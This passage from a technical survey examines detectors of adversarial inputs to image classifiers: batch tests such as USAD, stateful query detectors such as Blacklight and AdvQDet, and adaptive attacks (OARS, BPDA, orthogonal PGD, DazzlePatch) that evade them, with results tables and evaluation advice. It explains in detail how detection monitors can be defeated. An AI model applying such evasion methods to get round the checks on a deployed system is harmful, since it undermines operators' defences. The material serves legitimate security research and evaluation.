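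Earlier batch tests mostly compared averages. USAD instead uses two measures of spread in the last hidden layer. The first is the variance discrepancy. With a similarity function $\ell$ that equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, the spread $V$ of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between its members. The variance discrepancy between the reference set $X$ and the batch $Y$ is

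$$VD = \big(V(X) - V(Y)\big)^2$$

If pairs of reference images have an average similarity of 0.6 and pairs in the batch average 0.7, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.3, and $VD$ is 0.01. $VD$ increases whether the batch is more uniform or more varied than the reference images, so both are equally suspicious.

The other measure adds random noise to each image several times and records how its activations vary together, as a covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy then compares the matrices from the two sets, using a similarity function $\rho$ for matrices:

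$$PCD = \mathbb{E}[\rho(\Sigma_x, \Sigma_{x'})] + \mathbb{E}[\rho(\Sigma_y, \Sigma_{y'})] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho(\Sigma_x, \Sigma_y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are reference images, and $y$ and $y'$ are images from the batch. The result is near zero if noise affects both sets in the same way. USAD combines the two measures into one, accounting for how they vary together on normal batches.

To set the threshold, the test mixes the batch with the reference set, divides the images at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the combined measure. It repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the real batch scores higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. If the batch is normal, the original split is like any of the random ones, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit applies to a whole batch and holds only if the reference set matches the system's normal traffic.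 A harmless change, such as a new kind of photograph, can also set off the alarm.

The informed attacker could calculate USAD's combined measure, and minimised it while maximising the classifier's loss. The change was at most 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm.

| Test | 10 inputs: PGD | 10 inputs: informed | 50 inputs: PGD | 50 inputs: informed |
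|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

The variance discrepancy detects ordinary PGD better than the other measure but does worse against an informed attacker, who can adjust the overall spread quite easily. Combining the two measures gives the best result against such an attacker for any of the four detectors, though a larger change to the input might let the attacker match both measures more closely.

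Another, much simpler option for an attacker is to send fewer adversarial inputs at a time. Zhou and colleagues mixed ordinary PGD inputs with normal ones in batches of 50. USAD raised an alarm for 90% of batches when 20 of the 50 inputs were adversarial, and for 35% when 10 were. As the adversarial share approaches zero, the alarm rate falls towards the 5% false alarm rate.

If a service received 100,000 inputs a day in 2,000 batches, and 100 of those inputs were adversarial and arrived at random, about one batch in twenty would contain an attack, usually just one. USAD would raise about 100 false alarms a day and miss nearly all the attacks. After a correct alarm, the operator would still have to find the adversarial inputs in the batch. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the inputs by how much each adds to the score, but the 5% guarantee doesn't cover that ranking. Making a separate batch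 for each user could concentrate an attacker's inputs, unless the attacker spread them over many accounts.

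## Detectors that watch a user's sequence of queries

USAD compares a batch of recent inputs with a fixed set of normal images, whereas a stateful detector compares the inputs with one another. It is meant for services that people can reach only over a network. An attacker there has no copy of the classifier, and so knows less than an attacker at any of the three levels of knowledge described earlier. To find an adversarial input, the attacker usually has to send thousands of nearly identical ones.

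### Why remote attacks need similar queries

An attacker without the network's weights can't calculate a gradient and has to estimate it. A common method, NES (natural evolution strategies), adds small random changes $u_i$ to the current image and averages them, weighting each by the loss it produces:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x+\sigma u_i,\, y)\,u_i$$

The estimate describes the network around $x$ only if $\sigma$ is small, so the $n$ queries barely differ. If the service returns a label without probabilities, the attacker must also estimate the loss by checking how often the label changes around each point. With the usual settings of four directions and 50 queries for each, one gradient step takes 200 queries. The Boundary attack doesn't use gradients. It starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps along the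 decision boundary, which also produces many similar queries.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that, on ImageNet, consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that such a detector converts each query into a compact fingerprint, stores the fingerprint, measures how close a new query is to the stored ones, and rejects the query or bans the account if it finds a match. An alarm therefore means that someone may be searching for an adversarial input, though the classifier may correctly label the query that triggered it.

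### The first detector: a history for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first detector of this kind. It keeps a separate history for each account. Comparing raw pixels would be easy to evade, because shifting or rotating an image slightly changes most of its pixel values, so a small network $E$ first encodes each image as a list of 256 numbers. The training loss for this encoder is

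$$\|e_i - e_p\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\; m^2 - \|e_j - e_n\|_2^2\big)$$

where $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the encodings of an image and an altered copy of it, and $e_j$ and $e_n$ are those of two different images. The first term pulls the copies together. The second pushes different images apart until they are at least $m$ from each other.

The detector calculates the average distance from a new encoding to its 50 nearest neighbours in the account's history, and raises an alarm if that distance is below a threshold. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger an alarm if they arrived as queries in random order. After an alarm, the detector clears the history and the operator bans the account.

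The attacks could change each colour value by up to 5% of its range. The table shows their success rate and the average number of alarms per successful attack, which is also the number of accounts the attack would use up.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES, queries disguised by brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
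| NES, queries disguised by a trained autoencoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can judge another, and it starts again after each alarm. It can therefore raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, or 288 alarms over 14,720 queries. The attacks in the first three rows fit this limit, triggering alarms almost as soon as the detector could raise them. Only the autoencoder, which the attacker trains to make queries look different without changing their labels, went longer between alarms, at about 138 queries per alarm.

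The detector makes these attacks slower or more expensive but doesn't prevent them. With a history of 100 hours, an attacker who used a single account and paused before each of the 97 alarms would need more than a year. If the history instead held the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could fill it with irrelevant images each time, raising the cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to $1,500 at the Google Cloud Vision prices of the time. Storing the history is cheap by comparison, since an account sending Google's maximum of 1,800 queries a minute would fill only 5.5 GB in 100 hours.

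An attacker with many accounts doesn't have to wait, or to pay for irrelevant queries. The published version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that moved to a new account after every ban. The attack needed 328 queries, and the detector blocked six of them.

### Blacklight: one store for everyone

Blacklight stores queries from all accounts together and rejects any query that matches an earlier one. The store can hold millions of queries, so the comparison has to be fast. Blacklight makes a fingerprint of each query in four steps, shown here with the settings for CIFAR-10.

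1. It rounds the colour values, which run from 0 to 255, into bands 50 wide. The values 120 and 130 fall into the same band, so changing one to the other has no effect.
2. It writes the image as one row of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values and takes every run of 20 consecutive values, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. It combines each window with a secret random value, the salt, and applies a one-way hash function. Identical windows give identical hashes, while any difference gives an unrelated one.
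4. It sorts the hashes as numbers and keeps the top 50.

If two fingerprints share more than 25 hashes, Blacklight flags the new query. Moving one pixel value into another band changes at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so on average it affects about 0.33 of the fingerprint's 50 hashes. An attacker who doesn't know the salt can't work out which windows the fingerprint includes.

Blacklight finds matches by looking up each of the 50 hashes in a table, which takes about the same time however many queries the table holds. By contrast, comparing one ImageNet photograph directly with a million others took 23 minutes. The fingerprints take up about 2 GB per million queries. Li, Shan and colleagues cite a volume of 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation, which would require 600 GB of storage a day, and they suggest emptying the store every day or two.

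The 2020 experiments used five attacks on four image datasets. The table compares Blacklight with the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. In this comparison, the attacker continues after each rejection or ban. ECO searches for a good combination of pixel changes without estimating gradients. HopSkipJump is a faster successor to the Boundary attack.

| Attack | Median queries with no defence | Blacklight: queries flagged | Attack success | 2019 detector: queries flagged | Attack success |
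|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, probabilities | 1,961 | 98.4% | 0% | 1.8% | 97% |
| NES, labels only | 6,447 | 98.4% | 0% | 1.3% | 85% |
| Boundary | 2,076 | 68.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 82% |
| ECO | 760 | 99.6% | 0% | 1.8% | 78% |
| HopSkipJump | 957 | 96.4% | 0% | 1.7% | 100% |

Blacklight usually raised its first alarm within seven queries, or within 48 for the Boundary attack. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries on any dataset. CIFAR-10 gives the clearest evidence, because on MNIST four of the five attacks failed more than half the time even without a defence. The false alarm rate on ordinary test images was below 0.1%. The 2022 version reports similar results for eight attacks.

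Li, Shan and colleagues also tried to evade Blacklight by adding noise to the queries or by shifting and rotating them. Blacklight detected every attack that succeeded, but only in the sense that it flagged at least one query, which is much weaker than blocking the attack. They also considered an attacker who stops at each rejection and waits for the store to empty. If the store is reset daily, the fastest attack would take 1,092 days.

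### Attacks that learn from rejections

The salt keeps the fingerprint secret, but an attacker can still infer from a rejection that two queries were too similar. In oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), the attack by Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, the attacker uses rejections to make queries just different enough to pass while still learning from the answers. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses.

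The researchers added OARS to six existing attacks and tested them against the 2019 detector, Blacklight and two others, one of which protects a malware classifier. The best attack's success rate against each detector rose from close to 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. Changing the detectors' settings didn't help much. Blacklight's earlier result of 0% therefore came from testing it against attacks that didn't adapt to rejections.

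A detector can flag less similar queries to catch more attacks, but it will then also flag more innocent ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) studies this trade-off mathematically and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of fingerprinting methods.

### Following the probabilities over time

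Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use the network's answers as additional evidence. Their detector first collects similar queries, using a looser and more heavily randomised version of Blacklight's fingerprints, then checks how the network answered them. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probability of the original label should drift as the attack proceeds. Similar but innocent images should not show this pattern.

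Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector takes the class that the network predicted for the first one and lists that class's probability for every query in order. The Ljung–Box test then checks whether nearby values in the list are related. With $\hat\rho_k$ as the correlation between values $k$ places apart in a list of length $n$, its statistic is

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

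The detector raises an alarm if unrelated values would have a probability below 0.025 of producing a $Q$ at least as large as the one observed, so about one unrelated group in 40 should trigger a false alarm at this stage.

The tests mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with ordinary images and stills from video cameras. The results are averages over five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: detected | False alarms | ImageNet: detected | False alarms |
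|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The paper's summary gives the false alarm rate as "at most 0.06", but that is the ImageNet average, and the rate reached 9% in the test with the Boundary attack. The definitions are also confusing, because at one point Lee and colleagues define both rates as shares of the flagged queries, which would make them add up to 100%. If the false alarm rate has its usual meaning, 6% of normal queries set off an alarm, which is a lot for a busy service.

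The detector's first alarm came after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, much later than Blacklight's. It can't evaluate a group of fewer than 15 queries, so an attacker always gets some answers before the first alarm.

The evidence on OARS is weaker than the paper's claim of robustness suggests. Lee and colleagues tested only the first stage, the similarity check, with 20 images per dataset and two OARS attacks. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but with only 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. OARS may also have been less effective in this test. The same two attacks failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and succeeded only 35% and 55% of the time on ImageNet, while Feng, Fawaz and colleagues report success rates near 100% for their best attacks.

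Lee and colleagues write in their discussion that OARS does produce adversarial images against the detector, but only by adding substantial noise. This differs from their results table. The discussion and the table could both be true if the table counts only images below some level of distortion, but they don't mention such a limit when they define success.

### DazzlePatch and the newer detectors

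Three other detectors were also claimed to hold OARS to a 0% success rate. GWAD examines the changes between successive queries instead of the queries themselves. QPA links similar queries into graphs and looks for suspicious graphs. AdvQDet compares encodings of queries from a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial changes. Ali, Azad and colleagues tested all three in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

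GWAD and QPA were vulnerable to the existing Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. Against GWAD, it succeeded on 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images when it could change each colour value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 14.9% of attacks succeeded within the distortion limit that GWAD's designers had used. When it could change each value by only 0.01, 63.7% of attacks succeeded within that limit, which is the fairer figure. Against QPA, a strengthened Square Attack succeeded on 59.5% of ImageNet images in one run.

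AdvQDet was harder to fool. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 4.5% of images, always with the first query, when a stateful detector has no earlier query for comparison. Ali and colleagues therefore designed DazzlePatch, a patch attack intended to stop the detector from linking successive queries that target the same image. They also tested a defence against DazzlePatch that randomly crops and resizes each input. The table gives DazzlePatch's success rate on 200 ImageNet images.

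| Runs so far | Largest change allowed | AdvQDet | AdvQDet with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 49.0% |

The paper reports that random cropping reduced the attack's success by up to 26.5%. This is a drop of 26.5 percentage points, from 75.5% to 49.0%, so the attack lost about a third of its successes. In a single run at the smallest budget, it lost almost half.

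The success rates are cumulative, so an image counts as a success if any run up to that point fooled the system. Later runs also allowed larger changes, up to a final budget of 0.09, nearly three times the usual 8/255. The result after ten runs, 39%, is a better measure of AdvQDet's weakness at the budget its designers used.

An attacker can realistically repeat the attack if the operator regularly empties the store. With daily resets, ten runs would take about ten days, compared with the three years that Li, Shan and colleagues calculated for an attacker who stops at every rejection. The attack can also be adapted to random cropping. When Ali and colleagues did this and allowed more queries, success in a single run rose from 11% to 17%.

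### Innocent queries that look alike

Blacklight's false alarm rate was below 0.1% in its designers' tests and 31% to 42% in Lee and colleagues' tests, mostly because the normal traffic was different. The designers used unrelated images, while two in seven of Lee and colleagues' normal images were camera stills. These stills caused most of the false alarms, because a security camera that sends a frame every second produces much the same pattern of queries as an attack.

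The soft-label detector is meant to solve this problem. It raised no alarms on 100 sequences of successive stills for each dataset. The main test, though, used stills in random order, which would remove any trend in the probabilities. Real video often has trends, for example when a person walks towards the camera or the light fades, so the detector needs testing on footage with more movement.

Traffic signs cause a similar problem for AdvQDet. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, Ali and colleagues found that 91% of the signs for a speed limit of 30 matched a sign of a different class. A stricter threshold of 0.95 reduced this to 32%, but 73% of the signs for a limit of 80 still matched. When a query matches, AdvQDet returns the label it gave to the most similar earlier query instead of rejecting the new one, so a false alarm can make the system report the wrong speed limit.

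### Attacks with few queries, and the cost of keeping them

An attacker who prepares an adversarial input on a substitute network may need to send only one query to the real service. Chen, Carlini and Wagner state that their detector can't catch such attacks, and suggest combining it with a form of adversarial training that uses attacks on several other networks. On CIFAR-10, this training reduced the network's error rate under a transferred C&W attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but raised its error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

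Attacks that combine a substitute with a few queries are also hard to detect. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated an attacker who could obtain exact gradients from the service. A PGD attack with these gradients needed about three queries on average, and Blacklight missed 19% of such attacks.

Finally, the operator has to keep a record of what people send. Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out that storing users' images for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which is one reason they store encodings instead. Blacklight's hashes reveal less because they are hard to turn back into images, but an operator who has the salt can still check whether anyone has submitted a particular image. Deleting the records sooner reduces this risk but lets an attacker start a new run sooner.

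## How published detectors fared under adaptive attack

Most of the results so far come from tests by the detectors' own designers. In four studies between 2017 and 2021, researchers attacked defences that others had published, many of them detectors, and designed new attacks where the standard ones failed. They got past nearly all of the detectors, usually with changes too small to see. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four studies, so they are not independent, but all four teams released their code. The designers of most of the defences in the 2020 study, and of two of the four detectors in the 2021 study, confirmed that the attacks worked.

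### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. Seven of the ten had no public code, so they reimplemented those. They used a targeted C&W attack throughout and tested the levels of attacker knowledge in the order described earlier.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers claimed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use, and a fully informed attacker could evade all ten. Five added no robustness, three made the attacker change the image slightly more, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST.

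One of the ten detectors, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, builds detection into the classifier. The defender trains an ordinary network on the ten MNIST digits, makes an adversarial input from every training image, and gives these inputs a new, eleventh label. The defender then trains a second network on both the original and the adversarial images, deploys it in place of the first, and flags any input that it assigns the eleventh label.

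Carlini and Wagner first attacked the original network. The second network flagged 98.5% of the resulting inputs and gave the correct digit for half of the rest. It had learned to recognise inputs that fool the original network, so they then ran the same attack directly on the second network. This attack succeeded every time, with an average $L_2$ distance of 2.26, only 10% more than the 2.05 for the original network.

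When the detector is separate from the classifier, the attacker has to combine the two. Carlini and Wagner treated them as a single classifier with an extra class for alarms. If $Z_F(x)_j$ are the classifier's logits and $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's logit, which is positive for an alarm, the extra class has the logit

$$(Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

If the classifier's largest logit is 10, a detector logit of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 15, so the input counts as detected. A detector logit of −0.2 gives the extra class a logit of 8, so the classifier's own label stands. An ordinary C&W attack on the combined classifier therefore searches for inputs that fool the original classifier without being detected. Because the extra logit is on a similar scale to the others, a single constant can balance the terms of the attack's objective.

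The table covers every detector except the dropout one. Principal components are the directions in which a set of images varies, in order of importance.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial inputs | 98.5% caught on MNIST | Always succeeds; distance 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Second network that reads the image | 98% caught on MNIST | Always succeeds; distance 2.05 to 2.31 |
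| Second network that reads activations | 81% caught on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds; distance 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Unusual principal components | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds |
| Classifier restricted to the main components | Not reported | Easier than attacking an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of hidden layers | 62% caught on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Ordinary attack is enough |
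| Comparison of a batch with normal images | Misses batches of 100 | Ordinary attack is enough |
| Kernel density | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST; distance 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Blurring the image | Corrects 80% of low-confidence inputs | Succeeds; distance unchanged |

The detector based on unusual principal components worked on MNIST only because pixels near the border are almost always black in that dataset. The last few components mostly describe these pixels, so their values hardly vary among normal digits. The attack had brightened the pixels slightly, which gave adversarial digits large values in those components. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving these pixels alone. CIFAR-10 photographs have no black border, and there the detector could not distinguish normal from adversarial images.

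Kernel density detection failed on CIFAR-10 because, in 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density than the natural image it came from, and so was scored as less likely to be adversarial.

### Attacks that fail because of gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, some unintentionally. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

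Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row the same. The gradient is then zero, so an ordinary attack has no direction to follow.

Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when calculating the network's output, but used a smooth approximation of it when calculating the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a preprocessing step $g$ changes the image only slightly, the attacker can approximate it by doing nothing at all:

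$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255), the encoded network had 50% accuracy under its designers' attack but 0% under the new one. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had seemed to raise accuracy under attack to 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers had trained the network against their own weak attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one. BPDA also works against reducing the number of shades, one of the alterations in feature squeezing.

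The nine defences included the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector, although its designers had told Athalye and colleagues that they meant it for studying adversarial inputs, not as a defence. The designers had tried an informed attack on it by adding a penalty for high LID to the C&W objective, and reported that the attack never succeeded. But this attack had no limit on how much it could change the image. It could have replaced a photograph of a cat with one of a real dog, so a success rate of zero means that successful inputs existed and the attack failed to find them. The LID gradient depends on which reference images are the input's nearest neighbours, and these change as the input moves, so following the gradient doesn't reliably lower the score. This might also explain why an informed attack on GeoDetect's LID score once made detection easier.

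Athalye and colleagues attacked the classifier alone, without trying to repair the gradient, and continued until it was highly confident in the wrong label. With changes of at most 0.015, half the usual limit, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the adversarial inputs as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Raising the C&W margin had defeated feature squeezing in much the same way.

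### Detectors that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017 (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Their paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, selects thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and presents stronger attacks on all of them. At least four of the thirteen detect adversarial inputs.

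The noise test from *The Odds are Odd* measures how far adding random noise to an input reduces the predicted class's lead over the other classes. It caught the standard attacks.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| C&W, $\kappa = 0$ | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 |

PGD gives the wrong label an abnormally large lead, which noise then reduces sharply. C&W stops so close to the decision boundary that noise often reverses the lead. The detector's designers had also tried PGD with gradients averaged over the noise, which makes the wrong label more stable but still gives it an abnormally large lead.

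Tramèr and colleagues instead gave the attack a normal lead to aim for. They picked an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and searched for a small change that gave the input nearly the same logits:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the inputs with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%.

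A second defence, asymmetrical adversarial training, gives each class its own adversarially trained detector. The system accepts a "dog" label only if the dog detector recognises the image. Tramèr and colleagues expected this defence to withstand attack, because it was simple and its designers had tested it carefully. But the designers' attack was flawed. Once it had fooled the classifier, it raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. If the classifier's output was "dog", the attack might raise the truck detector's score, which did not affect the decision.

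The corrected attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, first making the classifier output that class and then raising the score of that class's detector only. It kept the best of the nine results. With 5% false alarms, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version, where the detectors also do the classifying, it fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, which suggests that 11% and 37% are close to the true values.

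Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a complicated generative classifier that rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities. Only one of the four terms in its score mattered much. An attack on that term alone, which ignored the detector, reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%, and the detector caught 10% of the adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10. A second attack, which made an input's internal features match those of an image from another class, fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

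The code for the two-sided test from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* had a problem in its PGD attack. The usual $L_\infty$ version of PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so every step has the same size. This code used the gradient itself, which can be as small as 0.00001 when the network is confident, so many steps hardly changed the image. The detector counts the steps of the same kind of attack to estimate an input's distance from the boundary, so the problem probably weakened both the defence and its evaluation.

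To get past both checks, Tramèr and colleagues started with a high-confidence adversarial input and moved it in a straight line back towards the original image. They aimed to stop at a point where, as with a real photograph, random noise still didn't change the label but a deliberate attack could change it in a few steps.

### Why adding the two goals together weakens an attack

The obvious attack for someone who knows the detector is to add its score, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, to the classifier's loss for the target class and minimise the total. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain why this attack can make a weak detector look strong.

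Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the loss by 1 but raises the detector's score by 3. With $\lambda = 1$ the total rises by 2, so the attack darkens the pixel instead. It does this even when the score is already far below the alarm threshold and the network still gives the right label, so it uses up its permitted change on evading a detector it already evades. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it would brighten the pixel, but a weight that small might leave the finished input easy to detect. The best value isn't known in advance, and there may be no single value that works throughout the search.

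Bryniarski and colleagues propose a selective attack that works on one goal at a time. Each step lowers the classifier's loss if the network doesn't yet output the target class, and the detector's score if it does.

These steps can undo one another when the two gradients point in opposite directions. A second version, the orthogonal attack, therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. If $a$ is the gradient for the current goal and $b$ the gradient for the other, the attack uses

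$$a_\perp = a - \frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b}\, b$$

For example, with $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = (1, -1)$, we get $a_\perp = (1.5, 1.5)$. A small step in this direction still makes progress on the current goal but barely changes the other, because $a_\perp \cdot b = 0$.

They tested both versions on four detectors that no one had yet broken. Honeypot deliberately trains weaknesses into the network and checks for the activations that appear when an attack exploits them. Dense layer analysis (DLA) trains a second classifier on the network's activations. The sensitivity inconsistency detector (SID) compares the network with a second one that receives a transformed version of the image. SPAM checks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, using a technique for finding messages hidden in images.

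The table shows the share of targeted attacks that succeeded with the false alarm rate set at 5%. For the new attack, it gives the better of the two versions. SPAM was tested on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Original evaluation | New attack, changes up to 0.01 | New attack, changes up to 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
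| SID | At most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| SPAM | 3% | 98.8% | 100% |

Even if the operator let the detector flag half of all normal images, between 44% and 93% of the attacks would still succeed at the smaller limit. The version of the attack also mattered. Against DLA at that limit, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal one only 37%, so testing only the orthogonal attack would have made the detector look much stronger. The SPAM result is less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced that detector's original set of classifiers with a small neural network.

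SID is the most relevant of the four to detection by mutation, because it relies on almost the same idea. Its designers argue that adversarial inputs lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary, so shifting the boundary changes their labels but not those of normal inputs. The attack on SID shows that an attacker can find small changes to an input for which the original network and an altered one agree closely enough to avoid an alarm. We can't infer from this how the mutation detector would perform, because SID compares the original network with one specially trained network instead of hundreds of mutants.

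Defenders can also use informed attacks in training. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes a method that trains the detector, instead of the classifier, on attacks designed to evade the detector. As thermometer encoding showed, the quality of the attack limits how well such training works.

### What a convincing evaluation contains

An adaptive attack has to target everything that affects the decision, including the classifier, the detector and any preprocessing. Tramèr and colleagues point out that designers often reuse an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Combinations of detectors also need to be tested with an adaptive attack. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), Warren He and colleagues defeated one such combination with small changes to the inputs and found that it gave little more protection than the individual detectors.

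The evaluation also needs to state how much the attacker may change the input and to fix the false alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms. Most of the detectors in these studies would have even lower detection rates at 1%, since the studies usually allow 5%.

If an attack fails, the evaluation should show that the detector was the reason. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradient masking is the cause instead:

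- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker who can't see inside the network does better than one who can.
- An attack with no limit on the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random changes within the limit fool the network where the gradient attack does not.
- A much larger limit hardly raises the success rate.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's GraphRectify results show the first of these signs, because single-step FGSM evaded the detector better than the 100-step attack did.

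Similar results from different attacks are more reassuring. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their verifier on CIFAR-10 with three different methods limited to 8/255, it accepted 57% to 58% of the adversarial inputs each time. They set the threshold using separate normal images and checked that every attack stayed within its limit. Their evaluation lacks an independent test.

Outside tests matter because designers can make honest mistakes that are hard for them to notice. Nearly all of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. More recently, three stateful detectors were credited with stopping every OARS attack, until Ali and colleagues evaded all three detectors. Publishing the code makes outside tests much easier. Code was available for all thirteen defences in 2020, but for only three of the ten detectors in 2017.

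### When it is enough to raise the attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that few real attackers have a copy of the system, and that a detector is useful if it stops those who don't. *Beware the Black-Box* points out that most studies of several defences had concentrated on attackers with full access. A defence that fails against those attackers might still stop weaker ones.

This argument only works if the detector stops attackers who don't know about it, and many detectors don't. The LID detector missed high-confidence adversarial inputs that weren't designed to evade it. Of the ten detectors from 2017, only the dropout detector did well on CIFAR-10 against an unaware attacker using C&W.

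Keeping the system secret makes attacks harder, but the detector may contribute little to this. Carlini and Wagner tested Grosse's detector against an attacker who had trained a similar network on different data. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average distance of 5.3, more than twice the 2.26 needed with full access. Without the detector, the same kind of attacker still needed a distance of 5.1. Nearly all the extra difficulty came from hiding the classifier, and the detector added only 4% to the distance.

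Longer computing time does little to stop an attacker. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence does not become more robust when an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Bryniarski and colleagues needed a few minutes on a single graphics processor for their CIFAR-10 attacks and a few hours for ImageNet. The expert time needed to design an attack is a larger obstacle, since Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy worked on every defence. However, once someone has published attack code, others can use it without that expertise.

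The defenders' argument is stronger when the attacker risks losing something hard to replace with each attempt. A paid service can ban an account after an alarm, and a person who holds an altered image up to a security camera risks arrest. A modest detection rate may be enough to deter such attackers if they have little to gain. A detector that forces larger changes also helps if a person will see the input. On MNIST, for example, the changes needed to evade kernel density were nearly visible. None of this helps much when the attacker can buy the phone or car that runs the model, because they can test thousands of inputs in private and use only one that passes.

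## Why detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that any detector robust to changes of up to $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of up to $\epsilon/2$. The classifier would be far too slow to use but would need no extra training data. Researchers had turned to detection because flagging an adversarial input seemed easier than labelling it correctly.

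### The theorem and its proof

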